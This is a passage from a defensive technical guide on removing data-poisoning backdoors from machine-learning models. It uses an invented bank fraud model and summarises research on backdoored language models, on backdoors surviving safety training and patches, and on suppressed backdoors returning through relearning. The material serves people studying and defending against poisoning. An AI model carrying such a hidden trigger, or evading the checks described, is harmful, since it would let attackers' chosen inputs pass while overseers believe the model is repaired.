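
The bank could build a similar filter by also scoring every payment with a clean model and reviewing those that only the clean model flags. In the invented replay, there were about 45,000 such payments in six months, or 7,500 a month. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 625 hours a month, but they might catch frauds that use a second trigger. A bank with an up-to-date clean model should put that model into service instead. The filter makes sense only with an older clean model, such as the March model, but its flags would probably differ from the current model's more often, which would add even more reviews.

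A filter leaves the backdoor in the model's parameters, so anyone who copies the model without the filter, or trains another model to imitate it, may end up with the backdoor too.

### Further training and pruning

The simplest way to change the parameters is to continue training on clean data, in the hope that the model gradually loses the planted behaviour. But clean records rarely contain the trigger, so almost nothing in them corrects the model's response to it.

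In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then trained the models on ordinary web text for 20 steps, about 84 million tokens in all. The attack success rates did not change. They also cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors persisted through standard safety training, the later stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

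However, some of the backdoors planted by Souly and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues weakened or disappeared during later training. A developer therefore can't assume that routine updates have removed a backdoor, or that they have left it intact.

Pruning relies on the idea that a backdoor uses its own part of the network. In fine-pruning, the developer removes units (the network's basic computing elements) that stay mostly inactive on clean inputs, then trains the model a little more to recover lost accuracy. Bouger and colleagues cite evidence for and against this idea in language models. In one study, switching off about 3% of the attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier words, could be enough to suppress a backdoor. In another, a trigger that switched the output language worked largely through the same heads that normally control the language. Removing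 those heads would probably damage the model's ordinary use of languages.

Results on image classifiers depend heavily on the attack. In *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), fine-tuning cut the attack success rate to 5% or less in each of 11 models with the BadNets patch. On a different network with different settings, it reached that level in only one of eight models with the same kind of trigger. *TARE* also tested fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a related method on models with four other backdoors, and only one of 69 attempts succeeded.

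Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, found a similar weakness in software that retrieves documents for a search agent. After clean fine-tuning, with or without pruning, answers to questions with the trigger still scored 23 to 30 points out of 100 lower than answers to ordinary questions.

### Gradient ascent on known poison

If investigators have found poisoned examples, they can use them to reverse the training. Ordinary training changes the parameters to reduce the error on each example. Gradient ascent changes them in the opposite direction:

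θ ← θ + η · ∇L(f(x; θ), y)

Here x is a poisoned input, y is the attacker's label, and η is the step size. Each step makes the model less likely to give the attacker's answer. Developers usually add ordinary training on clean data to preserve the model's other abilities.

Gradient ascent doesn't stop by itself once the trigger no longer works, because the error has no upper limit. Running it too long can ruin the whole model.

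Gradient ascent can also move the backdoor to another class. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) explain why in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the attacker's class has probability p, one step of ascent lowers its score in proportion to 1 − p and raises every other class's score in proportion to that other class's own probability.

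Suppose that, for an input containing the trigger, a model gives the attacker's class a probability of 90%, a second class 8% and a third 2%. The step lowers the first class's score by 0.10 and raises the others by 0.08 and 0.02. The second class gains more than the third because it started with a higher probability, whether or not it is correct. After enough steps, the trigger may produce a different wrong answer.

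In a fraud model, the only alternative to "legitimate" is "fraud", so gradient ascent could teach the bank's model to flag every payment with the rare value, including legitimate ones. The attack success rate would fall to zero, and the repair would appear to have worked. To notice the problem, the bank also has to test legitimate payments that contain the value.

### Shrinking the parameters that serve the poison

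Selective synaptic dampening also starts from known poison, but it edits the parameters directly, with no further training. It first estimates how important each parameter is to the known poisoned examples (F) and to the training data as a whole (D). One common measure is the average squared gradient, which is large if a small change in the parameter would greatly change the error. It then applies this rule to each parameter:

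if F > αD, replace θ with βθ, where β = min(λD / F, 1)

α sets how selective the method is, and λ sets how strongly it shrinks the parameters it selects. For example, let α = 10 and λ = 1, and take a parameter with F = 50 and D = 2. F is more than ten times D, so the method multiplies the parameter by 2/50 and leaves it at 4% of its old value. A parameter with F = 10 and D = 2 stays as it was.

Dampening has an advantage when investigators have found only some of the poison. Goel and colleagues found that retraining on the poisoned examples that were missed can restore the backdoor, whereas dampening never trains on them. The missed examples are still part of D, but it contains so many clean records that they barely affect the average.

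Dampening can also damage the model's other abilities. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) report in *Potion* that it reduced accuracy by an average of 5.68%, and sometimes by as much as 20%, in the tests by Goel and colleagues. They suspect that errors in the estimates cause this loss. If the estimate of D is wrongly close to zero, F looks enormous by comparison, and the method shrinks a parameter that the model needs.

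*Potion* instead estimates importance from the size of the model's output, without squaring it, which produces fewer extreme values. It also has a new way to choose the dampening strength when nobody knows how much poison remains undiscovered. The developer tries different settings and measures how often the model still gives the attacker's label on the known poison. When that rate falls far enough, the developer adds a margin for the undiscovered examples.

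Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup tested *Potion* on two sets of small photographs, with 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the images poisoned. The share of poison they treated as known ranged from a single image to all of it. They measured how far each repair restored correct answers on images with the trigger, and averaged the results over all these cases:

| Repair | Poison "healed" | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
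| *Potion* | 93.72% | 1.41% |
| Original dampening method | 83.41% | 5.68% |
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.68% | Not part of this comparison |

The figure for retraining is low because the average includes many cases in which most of the poison was still in the data, so it doesn't mean that *Potion* beats retraining once investigators have found nearly all of the poison. The main tests also used a visible patch as the trigger. Such a simple pattern may depend on a fairly distinct set of parameters, which would make it easier to remove than a trigger spread across the whole input.

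### When investigators know all the poison

Patching a model can fail to remove the effects of poisoning even when investigators have identified every poisoned example. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods, giving each the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. The methods included further training, gradient ascent, selective dampening and retraining only the network's last layers.

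They used an image classifier trained on 50,000 small photographs and GPT-2, an older language model with 355 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews. They poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the data in four kinds of attack:

- An indiscriminate attack lowered accuracy on all images.
- A targeted attack made the classifier mislabel particular images.
- A backdoor made GPT-2 misjudge reviews that contained a certain word.
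- A "Gaussian" attack added faint random noise to the training inputs. This hardly affects the model's answers but leaves a trace in its parameters, so it shows whether a method has really removed the examples' influence.

No method removed the effects of all four attacks. The table shows how much the methods differed on the indiscriminate attack, measured by accuracy on ordinary test images. A model retrained without the poison reached 89.2%.

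| Repair | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Further training on clean images | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to forget the poison | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% | 10% |

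Further training worked almost as well as full retraining here, but it typically failed against the targeted and Gaussian attacks. Gradient ascent left the classifier no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes, yet it helped against the other two attacks on the same kind of classifier. It didn't help GPT-2 in the same way. A method that works well against one attack may therefore be useless or harmful against another.

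Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures and tested both on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the parameters much further than the same number of random clean examples do, so a short repair may not have enough steps to bring the parameters back. Poisoned examples also move the parameters in directions that clean data barely affects, so a repair that trains only on clean data may never correct that part of the change, however long it runs.

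Most of the methods looked successful on a common check for leftover influence, which tests whether the model's error on the deleted examples is unusually small, as it often is on training data. The Gaussian attack showed that traces of the poison remained even when a model passed this check.

*MUBox* (2025), which compares unlearning methods, also assumes that the developer has identified all the poisoned data and finds that results vary with the type and setting of the attack. In its tests with falsely labelled images, one method kept the model accurate after unlearning 2,500 images but not 5,000. A method that pushes many parameters towards zero during further training achieved the best balance.

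### Where patches have worked

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) report much better results with gradient ascent in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*. They poisoned the fine-tuning data of language models that summarise documents. Their attacks reversed the sentiment of summaries, added toxic language, changed facts or introduced bias against particular groups. None of the attacks used a trigger, and the defender didn't know which examples were poisoned.

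The method looks for examples with an unusually large influence on the model, checks them for signs of poisoning, such as a positive document paired with a negative summary, and applies gradient ascent to those it flags. Across nine models and six datasets, it restored an average of 85.3% of the original behaviour, using a quarter to a sixth of the resources needed for full retraining. Scores on a standard measure of summary quality fell by less than 0.6%. When the attacker adapted to the defence, for example by choosing less influential examples, recovery fell to 78–82%.

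These results don't contradict those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, who looked for complete removal. A recovery of 85.3% still leaves some of the planted behaviour. That may be acceptable in a tool that summarises news, but not in a model whose planted behaviour lets frauds through. The conditions also favoured the defender, who had all the fine-tuning data. Between 2.5% and 50% of it was poisoned, compared with about 0.005% of the invented bank's training data.

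Bouger and colleagues found that removing one known backdoor can weaken others that nobody has identified. They tested six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors. Each trigger was a different set of three unusual words. The backdoors made the model switch language, change sentiment, write in all capitals or all lower case, or produce a fixed phrase such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

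To remove a backdoor, Bouger and colleagues inserted its trigger into 1% of their training texts and left the rest of each text unchanged, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor this way also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the two backdoors that changed capitalisation. The fixed-phrase backdoors largely survived the removal of the other kinds. Removing one backdoor suppressed another more when the two removals changed the model's internal activity in similar ways.

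Researchers have proposed that developers could plant a harmless backdoor of their own and then remove it, to try to weaken any that an attacker had planted. The developers would not need to know the attacker's trigger. But the researchers had planted most of the backdoors in their tests themselves, with similar triggers, and some still survived. A developer would have no way to know whether an attacker's backdoor was similar enough for this to work.

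Chapagain and colleagues build on the same idea of teaching a model to ignore a trigger. Their method makes two copies of each clean text, inserts the trigger into one, and trains the model to treat both alike. The quantity it minimises has four parts:

total = L_clean + L_pred + 0.1 · L_rep + 0.05 · L_reg

L_clean is the ordinary error on clean text. L_pred measures how much the predictions for the two copies differ, and L_rep does the same for the model's internal states. L_reg penalises large changes to the parameters. The method trains the model to give both copies the same answer, so it doesn't push the trigger towards another class, as gradient ascent can.

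The repair method was tested on 45 combinations of five language models, three classification tasks and three kinds of trigger. The measure was the gap between the repaired model's accuracy on texts with the trigger and that of a retrained clean model. The method had a smaller gap than the strongest alternative in 30 of the 45 combinations. In one of the best cases, its gap was 0.36 percentage points, compared with 12.10 for the alternative.

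The hardest trigger was an unusual sentence structure. With it, one model that sorted news articles by topic was right only 46.8% of the time after the repair, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model. The method also needs a good estimate of the trigger, which it gets by searching the data for poisoned examples. Chapagain and colleagues didn't measure how accurate that search was, so it is unclear whether the weak results come from the search or the repair.

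The bank could use a version of this method if its fraud model is a neural network. It would take payments with confirmed outcomes, copy each one with the rare value added, and train the model to give the original and the copy the same score. The model would then also ignore any real link between the value and fraud, but that loss may be small because so few payments have the value.

Arazzi and Nocera's method repairs image classifiers without needing the trigger or any known poison. After their test identifies the class the attacker probably wanted, the method searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign clean images to that class. If the pattern is compact, the method trains a small add-on to give the correct labels even when the pattern is present. If the pattern covers most of the image, the method briefly fine-tunes the model on clean data instead.

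The method can also skip the repair when the presence of a backdoor is uncertain. Arazzi and Nocera report that it was the only method in their comparison that both removed backdoors and left clean models intact. That matters to anyone who scans many models on suspicion, because most of them may be clean.

### What a patch costs

Researchers usually report a patch's side effects as the drop in the poisoned model's accuracy on clean inputs. Xu, Xu and Zhu argue in *TARE* that this figure combines several effects. The patch might reduce any model's accuracy, poisoned or not. The poison may also have already lowered the model's accuracy, in which case the patch can recover some of it.

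They therefore apply the same patch to a never-poisoned twin, a model trained with the same settings, random seed and data except for the poison. (The benchmark software they used doesn't allow zero poison, so most twins had up to ten poisoned images, too few to plant a backdoor.) The twin's loss is the "tare", named after the weight of an empty container:

tare = twin's accuracy before the patch − twin's accuracy after it

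The table shows their results for eight defences against the BadNets patch, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Defence | Loss on the poisoned model | Loss on the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD (imitating a fine-tuned copy) | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 (a gain) | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse (reconstructing the trigger) | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP (switching off suspect units) | 6.50 | 2.49 |
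| SAU (unlearning) | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU (unlearning) | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ABL (unlearning) | 9.4 | 33.2 |

Seven of the eight methods lowered the twin's score by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth, ABL, severely damaged it. Fine-pruning appeared to improve the poisoned model slightly, but it lowered the twin's score by more than a point. The poisoned models also started about two points lower than their twins, so the difference between the two columns doesn't measure the loss from removing the backdoor.

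The figure for ANP is too favourable because the number of units switched off in the benchmark depends on the attack success rate on test images, which only someone who knows the trigger can measure. When Xu, Xu and Zhu chose the number without that information, the loss on the twin rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

The amount of clean data available for the repair matters too. A clean model dropped 3.79 points when fine-pruned with only 1% of the clean data, but 0.28 points with all of it. The bank has millions of records it believes are clean, so it should do better than a company that downloaded a model and has only a small sample of its own data. The bank can compare two published drops only if the tests used similar amounts of clean data.

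A patch can even seem to make a model more accurate, possibly because the original model was not fully trained. Developers normally reduce the step size towards the end of training, which lets the parameters settle. In three of the benchmark's 16 attacks, the first reduction is set for the 100th pass through the data, when training ends, so the step size never falls and the models finish less accurate than they could have been. Fine-tuning one of these models then completes its training and raises its accuracy.

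Xu, Xu and Zhu confirmed this by swapping the step-size schedules of two attacks, WaNet and BadNets, and applying three repairs based on fine-tuning to the twins. The WaNet twins gained an average of 1.84 points of accuracy when trained with the unfinished schedule and lost 0.78 with the normal one. The BadNets twins gained 2.08 with the unfinished schedule and lost 0.50 with the normal one. Xu, Xu and Zhu also read 48 papers on backdoor defences in full, and found two whose claim that a repair did not reduce accuracy was largely due to these undertrained models.

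A true twin would be little help to the bank, because if the bank could train one, it would already have its clean replacement. Xu, Xu and Zhu also tested a more practical substitute, a separate clean model of the same design and training method. For fine-tuning, fine-pruning and two other defences, the substitute was typically off by 0.12 to 0.68 points. For the other defences, whose results vary more from run to run, the error was 1.58 to 6.79 points, so a developer would have to average several models.

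The bank can apply the proposed patch to a copy of its March model, which shows no sign of the backdoor, and compare the decisions before and after on payments with confirmed outcomes. At 2 million payments a month, a loss of 0.13 percentage points of accuracy would mean 2,600 more wrong decisions each month. The bank should count missed frauds separately from wrongly blocked customers, because fraud is so rare that a patch could make the model miss many more frauds with little change in overall accuracy.

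The loss on a clean model matters most when a developer only suspects a backdoor. If p is the probability that the model has one, the expected cost of a patch is

(1 − p) × loss on a clean model + p × loss on a poisoned model

If the chance of a backdoor is 20%, the figures in the table give an expected loss of 5.3 points for I-BAU and about 0.3 for fine-tuning. A developer who looked only at the poisoned models would expect to lose 3.85 points with I-BAU.

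## Choosing the repair and checking that it worked

The bank can patch its fraud model cheaply or spend more to retrain it without the supplier's records. The patch is more likely to leave the backdoor working. To compare the two, the bank adds the cost of each repair to the expected loss from that repair failing.

### Comparing the expected costs

Suppose a repair costs C, the planted behaviour survives it with probability p, and a surviving backdoor then causes a loss of L. The expected total is C + pL. Retraining has the lower total when

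(p_patch − p_retrain) × L > C_retrain − C_patch

The left side is the loss that retraining should prevent, and the right side is what it costs on top of the patch.

| Term | Meaning | Where the bank's estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| p_patch | Chance that the planted behaviour survives the patch | Trials on deliberately poisoned copies of the model |
| p_retrain | Chance that it survives retraining | The number of poisoned examples probably still missing, and the chance that some came by another route |
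| L | Loss from a surviving backdoor until someone notices it | Monthly fraud that used the trigger, the likely time to detection, and the price of a second audit and repair |
| C | Cost of the repair, including delay | Computing bills, staff time, testing, and extra fraud and manual reviews during the wait |

L excludes money the bank has already lost, because neither repair can recover it. A p of 30% means that about three in ten such repairs would leave a working backdoor. This is different from the attack success rate, which measures how often a backdoor works when triggered and might be close to 100% for any backdoor that remains.

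In the invented case, a surviving backdoor would cost the bank $500,000.

| | Patch | Retraining without the supplier's records |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the repair | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| Chance of survival | 30% | 5% |
| Expected loss | $150,000 | $25,000 |
| Expected total | $155,000 | $65,000 |

The bank should retrain. Retraining costs $35,000 more than patching and lowers the chance that the backdoor survives by 25 percentage points, so patching would be the better choice only if a surviving backdoor would cost the bank less than L = $35,000 / 0.25 = $140,000.

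### How much the answer depends on p

The chance that a patch fails is the hardest figure to estimate. In tests by Xu, Xu and Zhu, the same patch could remove one kind of backdoor reliably and another almost never, so a published average is a poor guide to how well the bank's own patch will work.

The bank can test the patch itself by planting 20 test triggers in a copy of the training data and training one model on that copy. It then applies the patch to one trigger at a time, starting from that original model each time. If six of the 20 triggers still work after being patched, the patch's estimated failure rate is 30%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

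| p_patch | Bank retrains if L exceeds | Developer in the next example retrains if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $700,000 | $990 million |
| 20% | $233,000 | $330 million |
| 30% | $140,000 | $198 million |
| 60% | $64,000 | $90 million |

With L at $500,000, the bank should retrain unless p_patch is below 12%. That is the bottom of the plausible range, so the bank doesn't need a more precise estimate of p_patch.

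Because the expected cost is linear in p, only the average value of p matters. If the bank thought 10% and 50% equally likely, it should use 30%. Learning which was right would help only if it were 10%, because patching would then be $10,000 cheaper than retraining. The chance of that is one half, so the bank shouldn't pay more than $5,000 to find out.

Some risks raise both probabilities equally, so they don't affect the choice between the repairs. For example, poison for a second trigger might have arrived through another supplier and might survive either repair. That possibility would still be a reason to look for the poison.

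### When retraining costs $50 million

A hypothetical large language model costs $50 million to retrain and $0.5 million to patch, and the poisoning has the same chances of surviving each repair as in the bank's case. Retraining costs $49.5 million more, so it is worthwhile only if surviving poisoning would cause losses of more than 49.5 / 0.25 = $198 million. The model's developer could therefore reasonably keep a patch that the bank should reject.

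Published training costs vary so widely that $50 million is neither typical nor extreme. *EngGPT2* (2026) puts the cost of fully training its language model at about €500,000. Retraining such a model would cost roughly as much as the invented patch, so there would be little reason to settle for the patch. The startup Arcee AI spent $20 million on four models over six months, including salaries and data, according to a company statement that Interconnects quotes. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million to train.

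| Cost of retraining | Example | Retrain if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Arcee's four models together | $78 million |
| $50 million | The invented language model | $198 million |
| $490 million | Grok 4 | About $2 billion |

A developer who repeats a training run doesn't have to repeat the research behind it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D computing over a year, of which 22.6%, or about $32 million, went to final runs for all its models. At OpenAI, final runs took about $500 million of $5 billion in 2024. Using the whole R&D computing budget as C_retrain would overstate the cost of retraining several times over.

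Retraining also has staff costs. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI attributed 29–49% of the cost of developing frontier models to research staff, although a repeat run presumably needs less of their time. Published figures may also be too low for the newest models. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total covers far more than one training run, but it suggests that costs have risen since Grok 4.

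The stage at which the poison entered can matter more than the size of the model. *EngGPT2* used about 250,000 processor-hours, only 4,000 of them (1.6%) for the final stages of fine-tuning and alignment. If the invented language model had the same split and the poison entered during those stages, the developer could repeat them for about $0.8 million. The threshold for the choice would then be $1.2 million instead of $198 million. To repeat only those stages, the developer would need a clean checkpoint from just before them and good evidence that the poison didn't enter earlier.

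### A patch now, retraining later

Most organisations can use more than one repair. They usually contain the damage first, then patch the model as a stopgap and retrain it at the next opportunity. *SoK* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, says incident response should provide for quarantine, manual fallback and continued service, as well as preserving evidence and reporting to the authorities. These measures give organisations time to make a proper repair.

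A stopgap is worthwhile if it prevents more loss during the wait than it costs. Suppose the backdoor would certainly remain without the $5,000 patch and has a 30% chance of remaining with it. The patch is then worthwhile if the expected loss during the wait without it exceeds $5,000 / 0.7, or about $7,100. The bank should count only losses that its manual reviews wouldn't prevent. Since it already reviews every payment with the rare value, it may not need another patch.

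The bank can retrain as soon as it has cleaned the data, without waiting for the first of the month. Developers of language models often have a successor planned already. If that model is six months away, the developer is only deciding whether to spend the $50 million sooner, and L covers just those six months. The successor won't fix the problem if the developer trains it on the same poisoned data.

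The bank also shouldn't retrain from the stopgap patched model or use its predictions as labels, because either could pass what remains of the backdoor to the new model. It should keep the manual reviews until the new model has passed its tests.

### When a patch isn't enough

If nobody knows the trigger, the bank can't measure whether a patch has worked, so any value of p_patch is a guess. A patch may still reduce the risk for a few weeks, but it shouldn't be the lasting repair.

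If only a small fraction of the poisoned data has been identified, that is another reason to reject a patch, even one that seems to work. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a defence that had only 10% of the poisoned images and edited one layer of an image classifier to remove the activity patterns that distinguished them. The attack success rate fell to 1.5–7.8%, depending on the trigger, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.2 points. But when they edited the last layer, a single training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images brought the attack success rate back to 76–100%. The same step on a clean model produced a rate of only 1–2%. Earlier layers of the patched model still encoded the trigger, and the edit had only stopped it from affecting the output.

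A company that keeps updating a patched model on data with undiscovered poison could therefore restore the backdoor by accident. Undiscovered poison is also a problem for retraining, so the bank leaves out all of the supplier's suspect records, not just the 550 known examples.

The rule also fails when the harm is grave. A hospital can't sensibly accept a chance of missed tumours that is 25 percentage points higher to save money on computing. It should use the repair with the lowest p, and withdraw the model if even that p is too high.

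A legal order can remove the choice. A patch won't satisfy an order to withdraw a model. If a court or regulator instead orders a company to remove the influence of certain data, the company may be unable to show that a patch has done so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no test of outputs can settle the question, because for any model they can construct another with identical outputs that still holds everything the original model had learned. The constructed model's hidden layer keeps the old information but connects it to the output with weights of zero. A log showing that the company retrained without the data is much better evidence.

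### The case for keeping a patch

Patching a model can be a thousand times faster than retraining it. Thota and Nilizadeh estimate that gradient ascent on about 1,000 detected examples takes 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor. Arcee's largest model took 33 days to train on 2,048 processors, according to VentureBeat.

Retraining without the supplier's recent records may also cause the bank's model to miss new kinds of fraud that only this supplier covers, whereas a filter for the rare value affects no other payments. Two clean versions of the bank's model disagree on 0.45% of payments, or 9,000 a month, so a retrained model will get some decisions wrong that were right before. A language-model developer that retrains has to repeat its safety tests, and prompts its customers relied on may no longer work.

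These costs belong in C_retrain. In the bank's case, they would have to exceed $90,000 for the patch to be the better choice. A lasting patch is most defensible when the trigger is exact and well understood, a surviving backdoor could do little harm, and the company will soon retire the model anyway.

### Testing the repaired model

The bank should set its pass criteria before it tests any patches. If it tries many patches and keeps the first one to pass, that patch may have passed by chance. The final test therefore needs fresh payments that nobody used to tune the repair.

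To test the repair against the known trigger, the bank inserts the rare value into 300 frauds that the repaired model otherwise catches. If the model passes none of them as safe, the attack success rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. This limit applies only to that trigger and that kind of payment, so the test does not rule out a second trigger.

Even a 1% trigger success rate can be too high if an attacker can keep trying. At that rate, 100 independent attempts against a language model have a 63% chance of at least one success. A rate of zero can also be a warning sign. The bank's clean March model passed 2% of altered frauds, so a sound model should pass about six in 300. A repaired model that passes none may be flagging every payment with the rare value, as might happen after gradient ascent. The bank should therefore test legitimate payments with the value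 too, and compare both results with those of a clean reference model.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tested an attacker who adjusts the trigger after the repair. Against the paper's own repair method, the adjusted trigger succeeded at least half the time in half of the scenarios. The bank should therefore test variants of the trigger by combining the rare value with different amounts, countries and merchants, and by trying similar values in the same field. Each variant needs its own 300 tests to get the same 1% limit.

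**Relearning.** A test of outputs can miss a backdoor that a patch has only suppressed. To check for one, the bank briefly trains copies of the repaired model and a clean model, which never had the backdoor, on the same few poisoned examples. If the repaired model learns the backdoor much faster, the patch left part of it behind. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), a patched model's attack success rate rose from 0% to 100% after one pass through five poisoned examples, while clean models stayed at 0%. The bank has to compare the models early, because any model will learn the backdoor with enough training on poisoned examples.

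Many patches fail this kind of test. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that as few as 50 poisoned examples restored high attack success rates after pruning. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), most existing defences gave only "superficial safety". The bank may still have about 50 poisoned examples to find, but they would have far less effect among 12 million records than in these tests, where the models trained on little else. The bank must delete the test copy afterwards, because that copy now has a working backdoor.

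**General accuracy.** Thota and Nilizadeh checked their summarising models on 500 clean examples every ten steps, and went back to the previous checkpoint if quality fell below 95% of the original score. That margin would be useless for a fraud model's overall accuracy, because a model that flagged nothing could still pass. The bank needs separate limits for missed frauds and wrongly blocked customers.

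The bank should report results separately for the supplier's kinds of payment, for legitimate payments with the rare value, and for any customers whom the poisoned model treated wrongly. A large drop in accuracy for a small group may barely change overall accuracy. For example, if the supplier's kinds of payment make up 8% of the total and accuracy on them falls by 5 points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points.

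The bank should scan the new model and its training data for unknown triggers, preferably with a method it didn't use to design the repair, because a scan that uses the same method may miss what the repair missed. A clean scan modestly lowers the chance of a second trigger but can't rule one out.

**Staged release.** The new model first scores live payments without deciding any of them, while analysts study where it disagrees with the old model. It then decides 5% of payments, and later more. That 5% is 100,000 payments a month, enough to reveal general faults, but only about 16 of them would have the rare value, so the bank has to keep running its trigger tests during the release. It should also leave enough time between stages for cardholders to report fraud, and keep an earlier model ready with the manual reviews in place.

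### Signs that a repair has failed

Some failures appear in these tests, and others only after months of use.

| Sign | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger works more often than on a clean model | Part of the backdoor survived | Resume containment, then retrain with more data removed |
| The attack success rate rises from one monthly model to the next | Poison remains in the data, or more is arriving | Stop retraining and check the feeds and labels |
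| The trigger now causes a different error | The patch moved the backdoor | Discard the patch and return to the saved model, with containment in place |
| A variant of the trigger works | The patch covers only the exact trigger | Widen the filter until a retrained model is ready |
| The backdoor returns quickly in the relearning test | The patch suppressed it without removing it | Treat the patch as temporary |
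| Several missed frauds share another rare value | There may be a second trigger | Start a new traceback from those frauds |
| Errors rise in one group of payments | The repair removed something the model needed | Restore checked records for that group |

If a patch fails, the bank should raise its estimate of p_patch before it considers another patch like it. If the retrained model still has the backdoor, the poison probably came by another route or before 1 March, or the retraining started from a poisoned model or used false labels. The bank has to check each of these possibilities and, if necessary, move the outer window before it pays for another run.
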